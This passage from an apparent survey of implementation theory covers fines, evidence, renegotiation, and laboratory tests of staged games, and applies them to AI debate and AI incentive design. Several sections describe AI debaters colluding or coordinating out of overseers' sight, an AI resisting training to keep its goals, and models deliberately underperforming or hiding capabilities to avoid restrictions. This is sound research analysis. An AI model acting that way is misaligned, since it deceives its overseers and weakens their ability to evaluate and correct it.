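Ben-Porath and Lipman's staged game looks very different from the one-shot mechanism that Banerjee and colleagues use for two agents, but both rely on fines that exceed the value of the decision itself. Nobody pays these fines in equilibrium, so it is easy to overlook how much depends on them. The results so far fall into four groups, according to what the planner has to threaten:

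| Threat | Where it appears | What else the planner needs |
|---|---|---|
| A fine larger than the decision is worth | Ben-Porath and Lipman's staged game, Banerjee and colleagues' two-agent mechanism | At least two agents who know the state |
| A fine as small as the planner likes | Ben-Porath and Lipman's one-shot mechanism, Banerjee and colleagues' version with lotteries | At least three agents who know the state |
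| The loss of a benefit | The ministry's budget, the ban on reapplying for a licence | Something the agent can still lose |
| Nothing beyond the decision itself | Glazer and Rubinstein's debates, Sher's random questions | A willingness to accept some mistakes |

In the last group, a debater whose case fails is still punished by losing the verdict. But the planner can't leave anyone worse off than that, so a debater who would have lost by telling the truth risks nothing by lying. That is why every unqualified licence applicant claimed to hold both documents when there was no fine.

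### Why not simply fine silence?

The obvious way to stop agents from hiding evidence is to fine anyone who shows nothing. Suppose the government in the building project knows that the environmental threat is either low or medium. The firm values the full project at 1 and the smaller one at ½, and it has a document only if the threat is medium. If it shows the document, it gets the smaller project instead of the full one, so a fine F for showing nothing works only if 1 − F is below ½.

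When the threat is low, however, the firm has no document and pays F anyway. It gets the full project but keeps less than ½ of the project's value after the fine. Any fine large enough to draw out the document leaves the firm with the harmless project worse off than the firm with the harmful one. The government can't refund the fine to firms that had no document, because it can't tell them apart from firms that hid one.

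The mechanisms in the table avoid this by attaching the fine to a claim. A firm that says "low" and shows nothing is consistent, and it risks a fine only if another informed agent says "medium", which implies that the document exists.

Even then, the planner has to make sure that nobody is fined for telling the truth. Suppose the threat is medium, both the firm and the environmental group say "high", and the firm hides its document. The group pays a fine because its claim lacks support. It would pay the same fine for truthfully saying "medium", because that claim would also lack support while the firm hides the document that a medium threat implies. Banerjee and colleagues regard this as the main difficulty in designing such mechanisms, and their sliding fine solves it by getting the firm to show its document.

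### Cutting a decision into a hundred parts

A fine must be large to deter a lie that can change the whole decision, but a much smaller fine will deter a lie that can change only a hundredth of it. Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, showed that under very weak restrictions on preferences, a planner with at least three agents can implement any social choice function "virtually", meaning that the desired outcome occurs with a probability close to one. *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, an experimental paper, describes the two ingredients of these mechanisms as playing the game in very small pieces and fining whoever first departs from the desired play. Abreu and Matsushima (1994), in *Exact Implementation*, made the desired outcome certain by adding arbitrarily small fines.

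These agents have no evidence, so the planner relies on preferences that differ between states. Banerjee and colleagues adapt the method to evidence. Suppose a project involves a firm, an environmental group and a local council. In outline, each agent sends one message that contains its evidence and a long list of claims about the threat. The evidence matters only in a small hearing, which has a tiny chance of settling the decision. Because so little is at stake there, scaled-down fines are enough to make everyone honest. If the hearing doesn't settle the decision, the planner draws one of 100 further claims at random and follows whatever at least two agents said in it.

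Suppose the whole decision is worth at most 1 to any agent. Lying in one of the 100 claims then gains an agent at most 0.01. The planner sets two fines:

- It finds the earliest claim on the list in which anyone departs from the truth established at the hearing. Every agent who departs from it there pays 0.011.
- An agent who contradicts the other two in any claim pays 0.0001.

Suppose the threat is medium and all three agents plan to say "low" a hundred times. They all lie in claim 1, so each owes 0.011. If the firm tells the truth in claim 1 and changes nothing else, the other two become the earliest liars. The firm saves 0.011 and pays 0.0001 for contradicting them.

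If only the firm and the council were lying, the firm's switch would also change the majority in claim 1. That could cost the firm 0.01, less than the 0.011 it saves. The smaller fine deters an agent from lying alone in claim 1. Such an agent can't change the outcome, but it might owe the 0.011 for a later lie anyway, so it needs a separate reason to be honest in claim 1.

So nobody lies in claim 1. Once the agents have worked this out, claim 2 is the earliest place a lie could occur, and the same calculation rules out a lie there too. The same reasoning then applies to each later claim in turn, so no lies are left. Without the split, the fine would have to exceed 1.

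Glazer and Perry's *Virtual Implementation in Backwards Induction* (1996) turned Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism into a sequential game. In a later game of this type, from Sun's *Three Essays on Implementation Theory* (2015), the planner fines the last agent to lie instead of the first, and the reasoning works backwards from the final claim. Whoever speaks last on claim 100 knows that a lie there would be the last one, so lying would gain them at most 0.01 and cost them 0.011. An agent who already owes the fine could lie again without paying more, but the other two would outvote them. The previous speaker can therefore expect to be the last liar if they lie, and so can everyone before them, back to claim 1.

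In both versions, smaller fines require longer chains of reasoning. With K parts, the fine must exceed 1/K, so a fine of 0.001 needs more than 1,000 parts. Sun notes that the game gets longer as the fines shrink, so it is debatable whether agents would find it simple to solve. Glazer and Rosenthal had already objected to Abreu and Matsushima's reliance on repeated elimination of bad strategies. In *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, Abreu and Matsushima (1992) replied that conventional decision theory accepts this logic, and that the paradoxes behind the objection don't arise when everyone moves at once. The second reply doesn't apply to sequential versions, where an agent may see someone lie early on and have to decide how to interpret it.

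### Who can pay, and who gets the money?

Small fines help when agents have *limited liability*, meaning they can't lose more than they own. An agent with assets of 0.05 can't pay a fine of 5, but it can pay the fines in the split mechanism.

However, splitting usually needs a third agent. Sun explains that with only two agents, the planner can't tell who is lying when they disagree, so it needs an outcome that wouldn't reward the liar, whichever agent that is. If such an outcome exists and the agents' preferences differ suitably between states, Sun's sequential game works for two agents with arbitrarily small fines.

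For strict opponents such as the firm and the environmental group, any decision that is worse for one is better for the other, so no decision can punish both. This is why small fines failed in Ben-Porath and Lipman's two-agent counterexample. The planner has to take a substantial amount of money from both sides, and neither side can receive it.

A planner may also want *budget balance*, where payments add up to zero so that no money leaves the group. But an agent who receives the money from a fine has a reason to cause the fine. If the group pays a fine when its claim lacks support, and the other agents share the money, an agent could profit by hiding evidence that would have supported the claim. With three or more agents, Banerjee and colleagues avoid this by giving the money only to those who supported the claim, or to everyone equally if no other agent supported it. Alternatively, the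 planner can choose two agents at random to play the two-agent mechanism and give any fines to a third.

### Punishments that both sides would rather cancel

If a punishment hurts everyone, everyone has a reason to undo it. In Moore and Repullo's bridge game, Dan doesn't challenge Carol's honest claim that the bridge is worth $100 to her, because she would respond by giving up the bridge and he would lose his $25. But the bridge is worth $200 to them together and costs only $150. If they could build it privately after a failed challenge and split the $50 gain equally, Dan would still get $25, so he would lose nothing by challenging her. If he were the better bargainer, he would gain from challenging Carol even when she was honest.

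Economists call this *renegotiation*, and it can undo a contract completely. Banerjee and colleagues discuss a case from Maskin and Moore, illustrated here with invented figures. A seller can spend $60 to raise a product's value to the buyer from $100 to $200. Both can see whether the seller has invested, but a court can't. After the investment, the buyer refuses the contract price and bargains for a new one. If they split the added $100 equally, the seller would recover only $50 of the $60, so it doesn't invest. Maskin and Moore show that when the investment costs more than half the value it adds, no contract survives renegotiation.

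Evidence can help here, but measurability isn't enough. Banerjee and colleagues prove that two parties can write a renegotiation-proof contract that works whatever their preferences are if and only if every pair of states with different wanted outcomes meets one of two conditions:

- One party can refute each state when the other state is true.
- Both parties can refute the first state when the second is true, and neither can refute the second when the first is true.

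The first condition would hold if the buyer had a private test that could prove whether the seller invested. Under the contract, a party pays the other $1 if it fails to support its own claim and $2 if the other party refutes that claim. No decision is worth as much as $1. Because the fines are paid from one party to the other, the two together would recover nothing by cancelling one.

The condition is strict because the contract has to work for any preferences. If only the seller could prove the investment, and only when it had taken place, neither condition would hold. But a seller who wants a higher price would show the proof, so a simple contract would work in that case.

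Sun reports that critics have objected to both Glazer and Perry's mechanism and Moore and Repullo's on the grounds that the parties might renegotiate, in the latter case because the fines are large. With arbitrarily small fines, the parties have much less to gain by renegotiating.

### Winning and losing as a punishment

Under AI debate's win-or-lose reward, a debater has the same chance of winning in every equilibrium, a property that Alice and Bob's energy game lacks.

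Let u(a, b) be the first debater's chance of winning when it uses strategy a and its opponent uses b. Suppose (a, b) and (a′, b′) are both equilibria. Then

u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b) ≥ u(a′, b′).

The first inequality holds because a is a best reply to b. The second holds because b′ is the opponent's best reply to a′, so it makes the first debater's chance as low as possible. Swapping the two equilibria gives the opposite inequality, so the two chances are equal.

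Alice preferred the joint lie to the honest equilibrium, but a debater who cares only about winning is indifferent between equilibria. If honesty guarantees the debater a given chance of winning against any opponent, the debater's chance is at least that high in every equilibrium.

But equilibria with the same chances of winning can still lead to different answers. Suppose each debater picks a true or a false answer, the judge chooses a true answer over a false one with probability q, and a coin flip decides the debate if both answers are true or both are false. If both debaters give false answers, each wins half the time, but either could win with probability q by switching to a true answer. When q is above ½, neither debater gives a false answer in equilibrium. When q is exactly ½, every combination of answers is an equilibrium in which each debater wins half the time. Equal chances of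 winning therefore ensure true answers only if the judge also picks true answers over false ones more than half the time.

Under a win-or-lose reward, the judge also can't penalise both sides when both mislead, because one of them has to win. In Ben-Porath and Lipman's staged trial, the plaintiff and the defendant both pay after an unjustified challenge. Banerjee and colleagues' two-agent mechanism has four payments. Only the one from a refuted agent to the agent who refuted it would fit a win-or-lose reward, since the others go to the planner. The full implementation theorems for two agents therefore don't apply directly to a debate with this reward.

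A developer could drop the win-or-lose rule and give both debaters a low score when both mislead. Unlike a court's fine, a low score doesn't have to go to anyone. But the debaters could then gain or lose together, so one equilibrium could again be better for both than another.

### What if debaters want more than a win?

Two debaters who care only about beating each other have nothing to gain from colluding, because whatever helps one hurts the other. This changes if they also care about the outcome of the debate. Suppose a win is worth R to each debater, and each also gains c if the judge accepts a particular false answer. If both keep quiet about the answer's flaw, the judge accepts it and picks a winner at random, so each debater expects R/2 + c. A debater that exposes the flaw wins for certain and gets R, so it keeps quiet only if c is greater than R/2. The developer can prevent this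 silence by raising R.

If the debaters can make binding agreements, a larger R no longer helps. Suppose that without an agreement each debater is equally likely to expose the flaw first, so each expects R/2. If both agree to keep quiet, each gets R/2 + c, which is better for both however small c is.

AI systems may be unusually good at making such agreements. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that an AI may be able to signal commitment credibly by sharing some of its code or reasoning. AI systems may also coordinate without communicating, in ways that people don't expect and would find harder to detect.

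UK AISI adds that subgame-perfect equilibrium may be too narrow for such systems. That would weaken the staged games as well. If the plaintiff in the injury trial could prove in advance that it would have to withhold its photographs if challenged, the defendant would have good reason not to challenge a false claim.

### Rewards that cost nothing

One of Bergemann and colleagues' examples concerns permissions. The AI can hide capabilities but can't fake them, and the punishment is the loss of a benefit. The designer caps what the AI may do, based on the capability it shows in tests. The AI learns a state between 0 and 1 and then chooses an action, which the human wants to match the state. An AI with capability c can't choose an action above c, and an AI with bias b aims too high by b. If the designer knew both c and b, the best cap would be the smaller of c and 1 − b.

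Suppose a weaker system has a capability of 0.6 and a bias of 0.1, while a stronger one has a capability of 1 and a bias of 0.5. The best caps would be 0.6 for the weaker system and 0.5 for the stronger one. The stronger system would then get more freedom by deliberately failing the harder tests. The designer can't punish failure, because the weaker system fails those tests even when it tries. Bergemann and colleagues show that systems reveal their capability only if the cap never falls as demonstrated capability rises. If stronger systems are less biased, testing lets the designer do as well as if it already knew each system's capability and bias. If they are more biased, the designer can do just as well without testing, by setting one cap for every system.

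The designer has more power when it can also set rewards. Bergemann and colleagues treat rewards for AI agents as free and unbounded, because a developer can increase them without paying money. In their *peer scoring* mechanism, the designer rewards an agent according to how well its report predicts another agent's report.

In the worked example, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In state 1, two agents both see a "high" signal. In state 0, one of them sees "low" and the other sees "high", and each is equally likely to be the one that sees "low". The human wants both agents to take action 1 in state 1 and action 0 in state 0, but each agent always prefers action 1. An agent that sees "high" believes that the other saw "high" with probability ⅔, and an agent that sees "low" knows that the other saw "high". The designer uses these beliefs to calculate the scores:

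| | Other agent reports "high" | Other agent reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports "high" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports "low" | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that saw "high" expects 5/9 from reporting it and 1/3 from lying. An agent that saw "low" gets 1 from reporting it and 7/9 from lying. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases. The designer also subtracts whatever the agent would gain from taking action 1, and sets the reward to minus infinity if the agents don't take the action their reports call for.

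The general version can implement any feasible rule in some equilibrium, provided that agents of different types have different beliefs about each other. Let M be the most an agent could gain from a lie, apart from its effect on the score, and let δ be the smallest expected loss of score from lying. To deter lying, the designer multiplies the scores by at least M/δ. With M = 1 and δ = 2/9, the multiplier is 4.5, but if the beliefs are so similar that δ is 0.001, it is 1,000, and a court could hardly threaten litigants with fines that large.

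Every agent can send every report in this mechanism, so it doesn't use hard evidence. The designer has to know what each type of agent believes about the others. The mechanism also allows bad equilibria. Suppose the first agent always reports "low" and the second always reports "high". The first gets 1 and would get only 7/9 by reporting "high". The second gets 1/9 and would get −1 by reporting "low". Neither gains by changing its report, and the human always concludes that the state is 0, which is wrong half the time. The first agent prefers this to the honest equilibrium, where it expects ⅔. Bergemann and colleagues only require the wanted outcome to occur in some equilibrium. They leave open the full implementation problem, which includes deterring collusion.

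Another of their reward schemes does have a unique equilibrium. Two agents know the state, and each chooses a number that should match it. One wants to choose 0.2 too high and the other 0.2 too low. In this case the scheme amounts to a fine on disagreement. If each loses 4.5 times the squared difference between the two numbers, their errors shrink from 0.2 to 0.02, and a steeper fine would shrink them further. The scheme relies on the designer knowing how the two biases are related and on the biases being opposed. If both agents wanted to choose 0.2 too high, they would choose the same wrong number and pay no fine.

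### Is a training reward a punishment?

In all these models, a punishment is a loss that an agent foresees and weighs against whatever else it wants. A low reward in training may not work that way. UK AISI notes that training can change an AI's preferences in response to its actions, whereas most economic models hold preferences fixed. If an AI knows that it is in training and wants to keep its current goals, it may try to avoid the change itself. How hard it tries would then depend on those goals and not on the reward the developer assigns.

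Bergemann and colleagues describe two ways incentives can affect an AI. In one, the AI understands that its behaviour will influence how people treat it later, so a threatened penalty can deter it much as a fine deters a firm. They cite experiments in which models deliberately performed worse after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Those models responded to an expected penalty, but the penalty was for honestly showing what they could do.

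Selection can also make a system look strategic when it understands nothing about its situation. Developers retrain or remove systems they catch misbehaving, so undetected misconduct survives. A penalty that is never applied has very little effect under this kind of selection. In the theorems, the fines deter lying and so are never imposed, but a system that learns only from its own rewards has to tell a lie and be caught before a fine can affect it.

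Very large penalties also lose some of their effect. Multiplying every training reward by 100 doesn't change which behaviour earns the most, so it can't correct a judge who rewards the wrong answer. It helps only if the system has other goals and weighs the reward against them.

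## What happens when agents know less, or reason less well, than the theory assumes?

A fine deters lying only if the liar expects someone to expose the lie. In the staged games, that expectation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the state is *common knowledge*, meaning that every agent knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. The second is that agents reason backwards from the last move and trust each other to do the same. Both are idealisations, and the staged games can fail badly when either is slightly wrong.

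### When the seller defers to the buyer

Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, study a buyer and a seller of a single good. The good is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if its quality is low. A court can't observe the quality, and the two want the buyer to pay exactly what the good is worth. They play a game of the same type as Moore and Repullo's bridge game:

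1. The buyer says "high" and pays 14, or says "low".
2. After "low", the seller accepts a price of 10 or challenges.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and may buy the good for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller gets the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

| What happens | Buyer, high quality | Buyer, low quality | Seller |
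|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer says "high" | 0 | −4 | 14 |
| Buyer says "low", no challenge | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Challenge, buyer accepts the offer | −1 | −5 | 15 |
| Challenge, buyer refuses the offer | −2 | −4 | −2 if quality is high, −4 if low |

When both the buyer and the seller know the quality, the buyer has no reason to lie. A buyer who says "low" when the quality is high would accept the offer of 6, so the seller challenges and the buyer ends up with −1 instead of 0. A buyer who says "low" truthfully would refuse the offer, so the seller doesn't challenge.

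Now suppose the buyer and seller each see only a signal of the quality. High and low quality are equally likely, the seller's signal is wrong about 1% of the time, and the buyer's is wrong about 0.01% of the time. Could the buyer still be honest in equilibrium?

Consider a seller who has seen a "high" signal and is 99% sure that the quality is high. The buyer says "low". If buyers are honest, this buyer must have seen a "low" signal. In Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues' example, a low-quality good produces this particular disagreement 1% of the time and a high-quality good only 0.005% of the time. The seller should therefore believe that the quality is low with probability

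1 / (1 + 0.005) ≈ 99.5%.

The seller now expects the buyer to refuse the offer, and so doesn't challenge. But a buyer who saw a "high" signal can predict this, say "low", and pay 10 for a good worth 14, so honesty is not an equilibrium. Making both signals more accurate in the same pattern doesn't help, because it makes the seller even more certain that the buyer is right.

Letting players randomise doesn't bring play close to honesty either, even as the chance of error shrinks to zero. Suppose buyers are almost always honest and sellers who saw "high" almost always challenge a claim of "low". A buyer who lies then loses about 1, so buyers never lie. But sellers who know this stop challenging, as before, which contradicts the assumption that they almost always challenge.

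Hard evidence alone doesn't remove this problem. In Ben-Porath and Lipman's staged injury trial, suppose the plaintiff knows the damage but the defendant's estimate is occasionally wrong. The defendant thinks the damage was 2 and hears a claim of 3. If plaintiffs are honest, the defendant should conclude that the estimate was wrong and that the plaintiff could prove it if challenged. The defendant accepts the claim, so a plaintiff who suffered damage of 2 can claim 3 without being challenged.

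### A challenge that nobody expected

Slight doubt can also create bad equilibria. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues construct one for the same game in which the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. This equilibrium depends on what the buyer would think if the seller did challenge.

Suppose the buyer saw a "high" signal, said "low", and now faces a challenge. The buyer can't use Bayes' rule to infer what the seller saw, because a challenge has probability zero in equilibrium. *Sequential equilibrium*, which extends subgame perfection to games with private information, treats the challenge as a mistake but doesn't specify which sellers are more likely to make it. If sellers who saw "low" are much more likely to make it, the buyer concludes that the seller saw "low".

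The errors follow a different pattern here. The buyer sees "high" and the seller sees "low" 0.5% of the time when quality is low, but only about 0.003% of the time when it is high. A challenge therefore leads a buyer who saw "high" to believe, with a probability of about 99.3%, that quality is low. The buyer then refuses the offer, because refusing is worth about −4 and accepting about −5. A seller who saw "high" expects this refusal and would rather take 10 than challenge and end up with −2. Nobody challenges, so the buyer gains 4 by lying.

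The buyer takes a challenge as a sign that the seller saw "low". This belief is hard to justify, because a seller who saw "low" would lose more from a refused challenge than one who saw "high". The loss of the honest equilibrium is more worrying because it does not depend on such a belief.

However, other games also have bad equilibria of this kind. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if a finite staged game implements a social choice function that fails Maskin monotonicity, then some arbitrarily small doubt about the state gives the game a bad sequential equilibrium. Every such game has a bad Nash equilibrium that subgame perfection excludes, often because the equilibrium relies on an empty threat, like Carol's threat to give up the bridge. Slight doubt about the state can make it reasonable to carry out the threat.

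The theorem doesn't apply to functions that satisfy Maskin monotonicity. For these functions, Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues construct a finite mechanism that is robust to small doubts. *Robustness of Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2016), a Bank of England staff working paper, objects that the theorem allows too many kinds of doubt, since people typically know their own preferences better than others do. But restricting the doubts in this way doesn't restore the honest equilibrium in the first example, where the buyer is already the better informed of the two.

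### What happened in the laboratory

In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018), Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested a similar game on 348 students at the University of Melbourne. The good was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, and the price was half the value the buyer announced. The fine was 25, and sellers could challenge either announcement. Each student played ten rounds with perfect information and ten with noisy signals, and met the same partner at most once in each set of ten.

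A buyer whose good was worth 70 faced these payoffs, assuming the best response to a challenge:

| Buyer says | No challenge | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| "high" | 35 | −25 |
| "low" | 60 | 20 |

Subgame perfection predicts that buyers never lie, because sellers would challenge every lie and no honest claim. But with perfect information, buyers who knew the good was worth 70 lied 30.8% of the time. The later moves closely matched the prediction. Sellers challenged 93.4% of lies but only about 4% of honest "high" claims, and buyers accepted the offer after more than 90% of challenged lies.

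The buyers lied because they didn't trust the sellers to play sensibly. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues ran a follow-up with 90 people and rewarded buyers for reporting their expectations accurately:

| Seller's move | Average buyer's estimate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges an honest "high" claim | 30.4% | 9.1% |
| Challenges a lie | 58.7% | 85.0% |

Honesty is worth 35 − 60q to the buyer, where q is the chance that the seller challenges an honest claim. A lie is worth at least 20, even if the seller is certain to challenge it, so a buyer who puts q above 25% expects to gain by lying. The buyers' average estimate of q was above 25%. At the actual challenge rates, honesty was worth about 29.5 and lying 26, so buyers who lied because they feared a challenge earned less on average than they would have by being honest.

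In 72.7% of the cases where buyers told the truth, their estimates implied that lying would pay more. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues conclude that much of the honesty came from a preference for telling the truth rather than from the mechanism.

Practice didn't stop buyers from lying. In the follow-up, the lying rate was still close to 40% at the end of sessions lasting 30 or 40 rounds. A buyer who always lies never finds out that sellers rarely challenge honest claims. About a quarter of buyers lied in every one of the last ten rounds and in at least 90% of all rounds, and they told nearly two-thirds of all the lies. When sellers in another treatment could no longer challenge a "high" claim, lying under perfect information fell sharply, which supports the view that fear of unjustified challenges had caused most of it.

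Noisy signals made things worse. Each player drew a ball whose colour correctly indicated the good's value 95% or 90% of the time, depending on the treatment. Buyers with a "high" signal lied 45.9% of the time at 95% accuracy and 52.2% at 90%. In a further treatment with 99% accuracy, buyers lied about as often as at 95%. Preventing challenges to "high" claims no longer solved the problem.

Even 1% noise is enough to cause trouble because the two players' signals were equally reliable in this experiment. Suppose both players are honest, the buyer has seen and announced "low", and the seller challenges. The buyer infers that the seller saw "high". The two signals cancel out, whatever their accuracy, so the buyer expects the good to be worth 45 and accepts the offer of 25. Sellers who expect this have a reason to challenge honest "low" claims too, so full honesty cannot be an equilibrium.

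Players in this game need only two steps of backward reasoning. Mechanisms that reduce fines by splitting a decision into many parts require far more steps, and Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2001) found that people playing Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism apply only a limited number. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues also cite a 1996 experiment by Sefton and Yavas in which versions of the mechanism with 8 and 12 stages did worse than one with 4, although in theory only the longer versions gave players the right incentives.

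### Paying to punish a justified challenge

A buyer caught lying may give up money to punish the seller who challenged the lie. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines led people to retaliate against legitimate challenges. Sellers who expect retaliation have less reason to challenge, so a larger fine can make lying safer and weaken the mechanism.

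Aghion, Fehr and colleagues estimated the strength of this motive using data from *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, an earlier version of the study. After a justified challenge, buyers would give up between $0.17 and $0.46 to take $1 from the seller. Revenge was more expensive in the Melbourne experiment, where a buyer who refused the offer after lying lost 45 and made the seller lose 75, which is $0.60 for each $1 taken from the seller.

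By the same calculation, Ben-Porath and Lipman's staged trial is much more exposed to revenge. A plaintiff who withholds the photographs after a justified challenge pays an extra $100 and costs the defendant $6,000, because the defendant pays $3,000 instead of receiving it. Revenge therefore costs the plaintiff less than $0.02 for each $1 the defendant loses. To raise that cost above $0.46, the court would have to increase the extra fine from $100 to more than $2,760. With a fine that large, a plaintiff would gain by forging evidence unless the forgery cost even more.

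Fehr and colleagues added reciprocity to the theory and used the revised theory to design a new mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling. *Getting dynamic implementation to work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) offers a more general solution, the Simultaneous Report mechanism, which has two stages and can fully implement any social choice function under complete information. Its solution concept, *initial rationalizability*, allows an agent to form any belief after a surprise, so the result doesn't depend on how a buyer interprets an unexpected challenge.

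Chen and colleagues prove that the mechanism is robust to small doubts about the state. In their experiments, it performed well with both complete and incomplete information, and it produced more truth-telling and greater efficiency than several earlier mechanisms. Participants were also willing to use it when they had a choice. Staged games can therefore work with real people, but the designer has to plan for doubt and distrust from the start.

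### Relying on a slight preference for honesty

Many buyers told the truth even when they expected to lose by it, so a planner might use that preference for honesty directly. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013) show in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* that a very small preference is enough. In their one-shot mechanism, applied to the injury trial, the plaintiff and the defendant each state the damage, and the court awards the amount the plaintiff states. If the two amounts differ, the plaintiff pays the court a large fine.

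The defendant's answer affects neither the award nor anything the defendant pays, so a defendant who dislikes lying even slightly tells the truth. The plaintiff expects this and tells the truth too, to avoid the fine. This works without any evidence, even though each party's preferences over awards are the same in every state.

The result requires *separable punishment*, which means the planner must be able to make one agent worse off without affecting the other. More precisely, each wanted outcome must have a substitute that leaves the honest agent exactly as well off but is worse for the other agent than the outcome the planner wants in the true state. A large enough fine meets this condition.

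The reasoning takes only two steps, and small doubts about the state don't introduce bad outcomes. An earlier version of the paper (Holden, Kartik and Tercieux, 2012) also extends the result to agents with private information, provided that, for each agent, the others together know everything that agent knows.

However, this works only if the defendant doesn't care whether the plaintiff is fined. A defendant who wants to hurt the plaintiff can do so without paying anything, by naming the wrong amount. A slight preference for honesty would not outweigh the kind of spite that Fehr and colleagues observed.

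### When agents don't know what evidence exists

A litigant may know how much damage there was without knowing whether the other side has found a witness. Banerjee and Chen study such cases in *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*, where chance affects what evidence each agent holds.

Their condition, *No Perfect Deceptions*, can hold even when no evidence refutes a false claim, because it is enough that one agent can't reproduce the evidence pattern of the false state. Take two states in which the parties have these chances of finding a witness:

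| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff has a witness | 80% | 50% |
| Defendant has a witness | 50% | 80% |

Neither witness can rule out either state. Even so, the parties can't pass off state 1 as state 2. The plaintiff could withhold the witness often enough to match state 2, but the defendant can't produce a witness 80% of the time when one exists only 50% of the time. The plaintiff would face the same difficulty in passing off state 2 as state 1, so the condition holds.

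The court sees only one case, so it can't measure these frequencies. Instead, Banerjee and Chen let agents bet on the evidence. Suppose both parties claim state 2, and the mechanism offers the plaintiff a bet that pays $1 if the defendant produces no witness and costs $0.30 if the defendant does. If the claim is true, the bet is worth 0.2 × $1 − 0.8 × $0.30 = −$0.04. If the true state is 1, it is worth at least 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $0.30 = $0.35. So the plaintiff expects to gain from the bet only if the claim is false.

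Fines for refuted lies must be large when the refuting evidence rarely turns up. If it turns up 10% of the time and the decision is worth $1, the fine would have to be about $10. Banerjee and Chen avoid such large fines by asking agents to forecast whether a neighbour will refute the agreed claim. If an agent forecasts that this might happen, the mechanism gives agents incentives to show all evidence, then uses a cross-check to correct the claims. The fines need only be about as large as the value of the decision.

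Banerjee and Chen also relax the assumption that everyone knows the state. If the other agents' information determines what each agent knows, a generalised version of the condition is necessary and sufficient for full implementation. If it does so only with high probability, the condition is still sufficient, and the expected payments shrink towards zero as that probability approaches one. Slight doubt is therefore much less harmful here than in the buyer-seller game. But each agent has to make several claims and forecasts, and people who distrust a three-stage game may find this mechanism no easier to trust. Banerjee and Chen don't intend it as a simple, practical procedure.

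### From students to trained systems

These experiments can't show how often AI systems would lie or retaliate. The students brought fears and grudges from ordinary life, and an AI system may have different ones or none. A system trained on human writing might imitate retaliation, but one trained only to maximise its own reward would have no reason to retaliate when doing so would reduce that reward.

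The argument about slight doubt carries over more readily because it doesn't depend on human psychology. An AI system that reasons well about a better-informed opponent has the same reason to defer as the seller does, if it is penalized for mistaken challenges. Under AI debate's win-or-lose reward, a debater that would lose by staying silent does no worse by attacking, so it has no reason to defer. Removing that reason helps only if the debater can find the flaw, and it also encourages attacks on true claims.

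Training could reproduce the problem of the buyers who always lied. A system that learns only from its own rewards gets no information about honest answers it never tries. But developers can make the system try honest answers, and they can run far more than 40 rounds.

In *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025) design a mechanism for agents that learn by simple rules, such as *regret minimisation*, under which an agent shifts towards actions that would have done better in the past. The mechanism has a unique *correlated equilibrium*, a broader notion than Nash equilibrium that lets agents' choices depend on shared signals, and regret minimisation leads agents to its outcome. But the theorem covers only social choice functions that satisfy Maskin monotonicity, and a function that selects the true answer fails this condition when debaters want to win regardless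 of the truth. A similar guarantee for such debaters would have to use evidence.

Kartik and colleagues' mechanism doesn't fit a win-or-lose debate either. Separable punishment fails there because anything that hurts one debater helps the other. A developer could instead question a second system that gains nothing from either answer. But training would need to have given that system at least a slight preference for honesty, which is hard to verify.

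## How do AI debate protocols take a claim apart, and what do they guarantee?

Two AI systems have read a list of 1,024 payments, and a judge wants to know the total. One system, the *claimant*, says $50,007. The other, the *challenger*, disputes this because the true total is $50,000. The judge doesn't have time to add up the list but can look up any single payment on it.

The claimant must now give one total for the first 512 payments and another for the last 512, and the two must add up to $50,007. It says $25,097 and $24,910, but the true totals are $25,100 and $24,900. The claimant could have given one true total, but not two, because the true totals add up to $50,000. The challenger picks a half with a false total, and the claimant has to split that half into two groups of 256.

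The same thing happens at every split. If the claimant's total for a group is wrong by e, and its totals for the two halves are wrong by e₁ and e₂, then

e = e₁ + e₂.

When e isn't zero, e₁ and e₂ can't both be zero, so the claimant can move the error around but can't remove it. After ten splits, one payment is left. The claimant has said it was $57, the judge looks it up and finds $47, and the challenger wins. A claimant that starts with the true total can give true totals at every split, so the last payment will match what the judge finds.

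The judge has checked ten additions and one payment. If each side could only state a total in a single round, the judge would have to read all 1,024 payments, because any payment left unread could explain the difference. Pointing out the $47 payment wouldn't help the challenger, since a list that includes it could still add up to $50,007. That payment proves the claimant wrong only because the claimant committed to a different figure for it during the splits.

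One round would be enough if both systems could write out all their work. Each would list the running total after every payment, and the judge would compare the two lists at payment 512. Both lists start from zero but end at different totals, so if they agree at payment 512, they must diverge after it, and if they disagree there, they must diverge at or before it. Ten such comparisons, each halving the range left to search, find a payment where the lists agree just before it and disagree just after it, and the judge looks up that payment. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a similar procedure, due to Canetti and colleagues, in which a referee finds the step where two accounts of a computation diverge and runs that step itself.

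But sometimes the work is too long for anyone to write out. Irving and colleagues use halving to count the primes below a very large number. If that number is 2¹⁰⁰, nobody could list a running total for every number below it, but a halving debate needs only about 100 splits before the judge tests whether a single number is prime.

### Which questions can a weak judge settle?

An amount of time or memory is *polynomial* if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time and give the debaters unlimited computing power. The questions that such a judge can settle depend on how many statements it hears:

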